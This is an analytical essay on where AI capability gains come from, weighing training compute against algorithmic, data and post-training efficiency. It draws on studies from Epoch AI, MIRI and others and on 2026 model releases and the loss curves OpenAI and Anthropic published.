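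Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the sixfold estimate, uses test results instead of loss. It takes capability scores from an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and relates them to compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. The logarithm is natural. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

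The first step is to find k from models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. Only three families had enough public data, all of them from Meta and with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. The second step is to work out b for the leading models of each period. It rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by:

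e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Llama 3.1 gives the highest estimate because it has the lowest k, which means that extra compute adds less capability and better methods must explain more of the improvement. The paper gives no explanation for the low k and treats the estimate as suspect. If compute grows fivefold a year, the full range of estimated efficiency gains, from 1 to 50 times a year, would put compute's share of the growth between 29% and 100%. Sixfold is a reasonable central estimate, but it is too uncertain to show whether compute or efficiency contributes more.

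MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reached a much higher figure. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. Its analysis measures catch-up, or how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls once some model has reached that ability. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and measures ability by their average score on ten benchmarks, an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each score level, the analysis draws a line through each model that reached it with less compute than any before. The weighted average of the slopes is a 57-fold fall each year, which the title rounds to 60, and the median is 16-fold.

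In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a LessWrong reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The reader argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily match them with less. When the author repeated the calculation without either model, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim.

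The average still depends heavily on one score level. At a score of 45, the fitted line falls 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average would fall from 57 to about 25. The median is therefore the better summary, and the reader who had objected also preferred it. That reader predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

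Even a sound catch-up figure would not measure progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's model. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Newer models may also score higher partly because they were trained on test-like questions. Reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, so their training compute understates the total compute their ability requires.

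In the studies Ho reviewed, estimates of how much the compute needed for the same ability falls each year range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. None fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute it takes. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

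### Which methods made the difference

Gains this large are hard to attribute to particular inventions. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet Ho points out that the two models' algorithms do not look very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the methods behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer and swapped one component at a time for an older version, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested five components:

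- the activation function, a simple formula that each layer applies to its numbers
- the positional encoding, which tells the model where each token stands in the text
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a stable range
- the learning-rate schedule
- the optimizer, the rule for updating the parameters

Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference, and the learning-rate schedule made almost none. The gains also partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted advantage of 21.7 times, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times.

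The figures for three other improvements come from earlier research: about 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.6 times for tokenizers and 3 times for data. All the improvements combined give a gain of about 76 times, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the missing gain to the effect of scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the transformers improved faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

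A small difference in exponents is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.08 for an old method and 0.10 for a new one. When a developer using the new method increases compute tenfold, a developer using the old method has to increase it by:

10^(0.10 / 0.08) ≈ 17.8

The new method's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute. A fivefold advantage at 10¹⁷ FLOP would become almost 90-fold at 10²² FLOP.

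Few other changes had a benefit that grew with scale. A transformer with older components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one, and the choice between two common optimizers made no difference to the rate. The other exception was the move from the 2020 advice on parameters and data to the Chinchilla ratio. The two are about equally good for small models, but following the 2020 advice wastes more compute as models grow.

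Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 advice to the Chinchilla ratio | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 times | 100% |

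Two changes account for 88% of the gain. Ho and colleagues had attributed only about a fifth of the gain they found to the transformer. The new total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements that nobody has tested might explain the gap.

For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions brought a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years. The companies with the largest budgets gained far more from the same published methods.

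The weakest part of the study is its extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the table depends on the curves staying straight across another five orders of magnitude. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice. But the main finding does not depend on exact numbers, since the two changes still supplied most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in exponents 25% larger or smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale, while multi-query attention, a later change to the transformer's design, saved almost no training compute.

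### Why scale and methods are hard to separate

If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise for years without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, a growth rate of zero. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because they use different baselines.

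This undermines the calculation that gave compute 59% or 47% of the growth, because that calculation treats compute and efficiency as independent. Part of the gain from transformers appeared only because developers had more compute, and the extra compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs. That part of the gain depended on both factors, so any rule for dividing it between them is arbitrary. Epoch AI's equation has the same problem because it keeps k fixed, which assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. The paper acknowledges this assumption but includes too little data to test it.

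It also matters for forecasts, because if training compute stopped growing, some of the yearly efficiency gain would probably stop too, even if researchers kept inventing methods at the same pace.

The distortion is largest in comparisons that span many years. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects it to be small in AI companies' own figures, because the companies probably measure their progress every few months. Training compute grows little in that time, so most of the measured gain should come from new methods.

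Scale doesn't explain all AI progress either. Ho observes that models have recently improved over the course of a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### Better data

Studies of algorithmic progress usually credit algorithms with any gain that doesn't come from more compute, including gains from better training data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that much of this gain comes from the data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, but it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast numbers of synthetic mathematics problems, programs and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Llama 2 to a child who has never seen an exam and Qwen3 to one drilled for exams since birth, who would score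 higher even if the two were equally bright.

AI companies also spend heavily on such material. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data written or labelled by people, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data while holding compute fixed. Patel and Han ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with the combinations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to select the pages most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han compared the models'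 scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because the models' losses were not comparable.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 per year. The separate gains multiply to 44, so here too the improvements partly overlapped.

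This is good evidence that data mattered more than design for small models, but weaker evidence for large ones. GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han expect careful selection to help small models most, because they can't hold much and gain more from leaving out poor text. A large model can absorb more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Many design improvements are also meant to keep large training runs from failing, and small runs can't show that benefit.

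The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The tests consisted mostly of questions in everyday English, and a programming test might have reversed the order.

Gundlach and colleagues attributed a much smaller role to data, but they measured loss on web text. Practice with exam questions can raise a model's exam scores without making it much better at predicting web pages. A co-author said in the discussion of Millidge's essay that the study does not show how much data contributed to test performance. The two results are therefore compatible, and they show that the size of an efficiency gain depends on which measure of performance is used.

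### Compute for research

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

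The claim about algorithms concerns what changed from one finished model to the next. Whether it holds for a company depends on how fast that company's training runs grow. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, methods account for 53% of the combined growth. If a company only doubled its training compute each year, with the same gain in efficiency, methods would account for log 6 / log 12, or about 72%. Anthropic may be closer to the second case, since most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

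The claim about compute concerns how researchers find better methods. They have to test their ideas by training models, and most of those models never reach the public. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

rate of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by AI systems as well as people. Quadrupling research compute alone makes progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45), while quadrupling both compute and labour makes it four times as fast. The exponents are assumptions from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, so the exact figures matter less than the idea that neither input can fully replace the other.

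Training compute for a finished model leaves out these experiments, so a company can spend far more on compute each year while the figure for its best model hardly changes. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Only part of that total is for research, since it also includes the cost of running models for customers.

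In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also assume that investment in compute produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Research needs even more compute when a method helps only large models, because the method may look useless in a small trial, and a company that can't afford larger trials may never discover that it works.

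## GPT-4.5, reasoning models and where the compute goes

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, tested what a much larger pretraining run could achieve on its own. It scored higher than any earlier model without reasoning training, but reasoning models trained with far less compute already scored higher still. In April, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, and it did so in July.

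### What ten times the pretraining bought

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow puts the pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. That fits the account of Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. He said the company was aiming for another tenfold jump and spread the training over several clusters because no single one was big enough.

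Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a leak according to which GPT-4 took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. If training reached 30% of that for 95 days, the total would be:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

GPT-4.5 would then have used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although every number in that chain is an outside estimate.

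The table gives scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Reasoning training | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Yes | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No | 137.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |

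Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out three days before GPT-4.5 and scored four points higher. o3 scored more than nine points higher than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining loss, as Radar Digital reports.

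GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 on the index and was much cheaper. On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

Many people took GPT-4.5's reception as a sign that scaling had stopped working. To check, tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so their methods should differ little. tmychow extended their trend from GPT-4 to ten times its compute to predict GPT-4.5's score, and the real model matched or beat the prediction. The extra compute therefore seems to have produced the usual gain. But GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4 and should also have benefited from better methods, so merely matching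 a trend based on compute would be a modest result.

OpenAI may have cared more about programming. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model. GPT-4.5 scored three points higher on the ECI, but a higher general score did not necessarily mean it was better for the customers OpenAI was competing for.

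### Reasoning training and thinking time

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to answer a long problem straight away, it can use only the computation for a few tokens. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, often using thousands of tokens, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. It can split a problem into parts, check a result and start again if the result is wrong.

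Reinforcement learning makes this extra text useful by rewarding the chains of steps that end in a correct answer, so nobody has to write out the right steps in advance. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check a mathematical answer immediately and test code by running it.

Longer thinking uses more compute every time someone asks a question. At about two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 10¹⁴ operations to write 500 tokens and 4 × 10¹⁵, or 40 times as many, to write 20,000. The model's training compute is the same in both cases.

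In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to think for longest. It estimated that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Across models, Denain found gains of 12 and 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The last column below shows what 10% more compute would add at those rates.

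| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high | Gain in points | Expected from 10% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48% | 77% | 29 | 0.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 50% | 95% | 45 | 0.7 |

Ordinary pretraining could not account for gains of this size, even if the compute estimate were several times too low. But OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o. The comparison also combines the effects of training and thinking time, because o1-high had far more time to think.

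DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a better-documented case because its starting point is known. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. That is a bigger share than Epoch AI estimates for o1, but still small for such a large gain.

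Both examples depend on a strong base model, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one. Even so, two models with the same pretraining can end up with very different abilities.

The July 2025 version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also scored higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI, at 140.6, even though it did not produce long chains of reasoning. It took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a sixtieth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so Kimi K2 may not have been better, but it was at least close.

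### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

Each earlier generation of GPT took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. However, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods in post-training let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because the data are limited and the saving varies between benchmarks.

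Several factors could explain why OpenAI did not apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Reinforcement learning experiments are slower and more expensive with a larger model, because every attempt at a task takes more compute. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality tasks to train on. Competitors were catching up, especially in coding, and a smaller model was quicker to finish and cheaper to run.

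Chips were another limit. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

These reasons could explain a pause in pretraining growth without showing that it had stopped helping. Scaling post-training instead of pretraining also saves less compute as post-training grows. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1. Tripling post-training raises the total by only 2%. After two tenfold increases, post-training also takes 100 units, and tripling it doubles the total. According to one estimate in Epoch AI's article, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, so in this example it would match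 pretraining in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

### What a training total leaves out

Epoch AI's compute totals include both pretraining and post-training and count every operation equally. An operation used for reasoning training can raise scores far more than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can have very different scores. The totals also leave out several other uses of compute.

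Distillation, the method behind DistilBERT, trains a small "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to all the possible next tokens. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone. The published compute figure usually covers only the student's training, but a full account would also include training the teacher and producing its predictions. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models partly in this way, with a much larger model called Behemoth as the teacher.

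Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because a developer can use one model to write training text for another. For Microsoft's Phi-4, generating such data with GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget, though Phi-4 is an extreme case. The practice has also spread beyond text. Moonshot AI used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It is hard to say how much of the helper model's compute should count towards the new model.

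Reinforcement learning often also needs a reward model, a separate model that grades attempts when a simple program can't. Training one can involve generating and judging millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The usual compute totals omit the compute these models use.

Tools make a model more capable after training has finished. OpenAI's o3 scores considerably higher when it can use them, and Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files and other programs so it can do longer coding jobs. These tools don't change the model's training compute, which also matters for laws that use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny.

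A complete compute total would not necessarily be a better guide to ability than a partial one, because nobody has a good formula for how much each kind of compute contributes, and the contributions depend on one another. For instance, reasoning training works better with a stronger base model and a more accurate reward model.

### The research behind the final run

Even a complete account of one model would leave out most of a developer's research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of training released models with total spending on research compute at three companies. Most of that spending went on experiments, synthetic data, failed ideas and models that were never released.

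| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from training compute:

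cost = FLOP / (peak speed × share of peak used × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips, at 25% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu allowed for 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and prices from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on a video model whose compute they had to guess. The share falls to about 12% if the training figure excludes the company's video models.

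The percentages also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they get fewer operations per dollar. If research ran at half the efficiency of final training, OpenAI's final runs, at 9.6% of spending, would account for about 18% of operations, which is still a minority.

This is why the fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 does not mean OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Companies rarely disclose such figures, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now publicly reports the allocation of compute, among other measures.

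### How much faster models improved

Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, against 6 before. The estimate comes from two straight lines, one fitted to ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and the other to 13 reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The second line starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the first, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

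Training compute does not explain the change. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If their compute had grown fivefold each year, as it did for the largest runs, it would have increased about 56-fold. Some of the largest runs, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce models that were clearly better than their rivals.

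Reasoning training is the most likely cause of the acceleration, but the timing leaves some doubt. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The two lines also cover largely different periods, so any other improvement that arrived after 2024 makes the second one steeper.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same acceleration in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and tested how well each predicted later ones. On the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall, with progress two to three times faster on the reasoning line. The fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because WeirdML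 allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration harder to detect.

The three measures on which progress accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. Progress may have accelerated less in work that is harder to check.

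### Claude Mythos Preview and the return of size

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may have improved on earlier models because its pretrained model was larger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and gains above the company's previous trend. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

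Mythos Preview was a large jump for Anthropic but a small one for the industry. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reads Anthropic's own version of the capability index as showing six months of progress in two. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and got a score of about 161 for Mythos Preview, which may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 159.6 that week, so the model was only about five weeks ahead of it. Opus 4.6, at 155.0, had been two points below the line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 later that month.

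Results in cybersecurity are similarly mixed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, so a pass-or-fail result exaggerates the difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who observe that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

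Todd considers an unusually large increase in training compute one of the two most plausible explanations for the jump. The other is chance or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The system card doesn't show which is right, because it gives neither a parameter count nor a compute figure. It lists web pages, private datasets and synthetic data from other models as training material, and mentions "substantial post-training". According to AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter*, there is also no official source for the claim that the later Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters.

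The main evidence that the model is larger is its price. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, and Todd takes this as a sign that the model is about five times larger. But price also reflects profit margins, the supply of chips and how efficiently a company runs its models. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input but 10 times as much for output, so the two ratios can't both equal the difference in size. Even a correct estimate of size isn't enough to determine the training compute, because a model five times larger takes 5 times the compute if it trains on the same amount of text, and 25 times if the text grows in proportion.

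Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that this figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, points out that the Mythos models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". He considers 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for Claude Fable 5, a closely related model. Nesov had earlier estimated the same amount for the Opus 4 models, but now thinks that several of them took less than 10²⁶. If so, his earlier estimate was at least three times too high for those models.

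If Mythos Preview is much larger than Opus 4.6, its success is still compatible with GPT-4.5's disappointing results. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without reasoning training, while Anthropic put Mythos Preview through extensive post-training. A larger base model may have made that reinforcement learning more effective.

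## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3, yet o3 is the more capable model. Outsiders could not make this comparison until late 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic published their models' losses, which AI companies rarely share. Loss has a clear advantage over size as a measure of progress because it reflects better methods and data as well as extra compute. But it covers only pretraining, and each company measures it on its own private text.

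### Pachocki's case for loss

OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence" on 22 November 2026. In it, Pachocki accepts that developers use many techniques but argues that most only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

Code shows why predicting the next token might require ability. Suppose a file defines a function and then tests it, and the next token is the result the test should give. A model that has learned only which words tend to occur together can only guess a plausible number. To give the right number a high probability, a model has to work out what the function does.

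OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase. According to Lockwood's notes on a talk about GPT-4.5, it does this because the code has never been public, so a model can't have memorised it from the web. OpenAI's researchers joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

The table combines values from Pachocki, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with two from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

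| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

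Small differences in loss per token add up over a long text. The loss falls by 0.15 per token between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, that makes the correct text e¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, times more probable.

The last row is a forecast, and loss is of little use for predicting which abilities will appear at which value. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. Researchers have the same difficulty with breakthrough tasks, where scores stay flat and then jump while the loss falls smoothly.

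Pachocki also proposes that companies adopt common safety limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A limit on training compute would become looser every year as methods improved, whereas a limit on loss would take those improvements into account. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, also quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, similarly called loss "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

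### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain plotted OpenAI's figures against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

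The earlier line averages two different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It then hardly changed for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the new decline began with GPT-5.3.

Some of that decline only brought the loss back to a level OpenAI had already reached. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier, before OpenAI went back to base models with higher losses. From GPT-4.5 to a model with a loss of 0.76 about a year and a half later, the loss fell by roughly 0.08 a year. That is between three and four times the earlier rate, which is still a large acceleration but about half as large as the headline figure.

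More compute is one possible cause. GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much compute would have been needed, since outside estimates put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's and its loss was 0.034 lower. If every further tenfold increase brought the same gain, the number of tenfold steps from 0.876 to 0.76 would be:

(0.876 − 0.76) / 0.034 ≈ 3.4

That means OpenAI would have needed about 2,600 times the compute of GPT-4.5, or 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In early 2025, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Even if each tenfold increase in compute had brought twice the gain, OpenAI would have needed about 50 times GPT-4.5's compute. The calculation uses only one pair of models, but it suggests that extra compute was not the main cause of the improvement.

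Better methods and data are a more plausible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticised METR's analysis for omitting an explanation based on public information. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research all at once, and then quickly used computing power it had been unable to exploit before.

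The timing fits this explanation. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and gw counts five to six months from Spud to GPT-6.2. The long flat stretch before 2026 is also consistent with it. gw does not claim the explanation is definitely right, only that alternatives should have to explain the data better. If it is right, much of the fall was a one-time catch-up, and extending the steep line into 2027 would predict too much progress.

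The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One concern is that the test consists of code, which developers have emphasized more in training recent models. The models' loss could therefore fall faster on code than on other text.

A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. o200k has about twice as many possible tokens, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, which raises the loss per token. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 on the old tokenizer, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide some progress. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the switch, but a change made in 2024 can't by itself explain a break in 2026.

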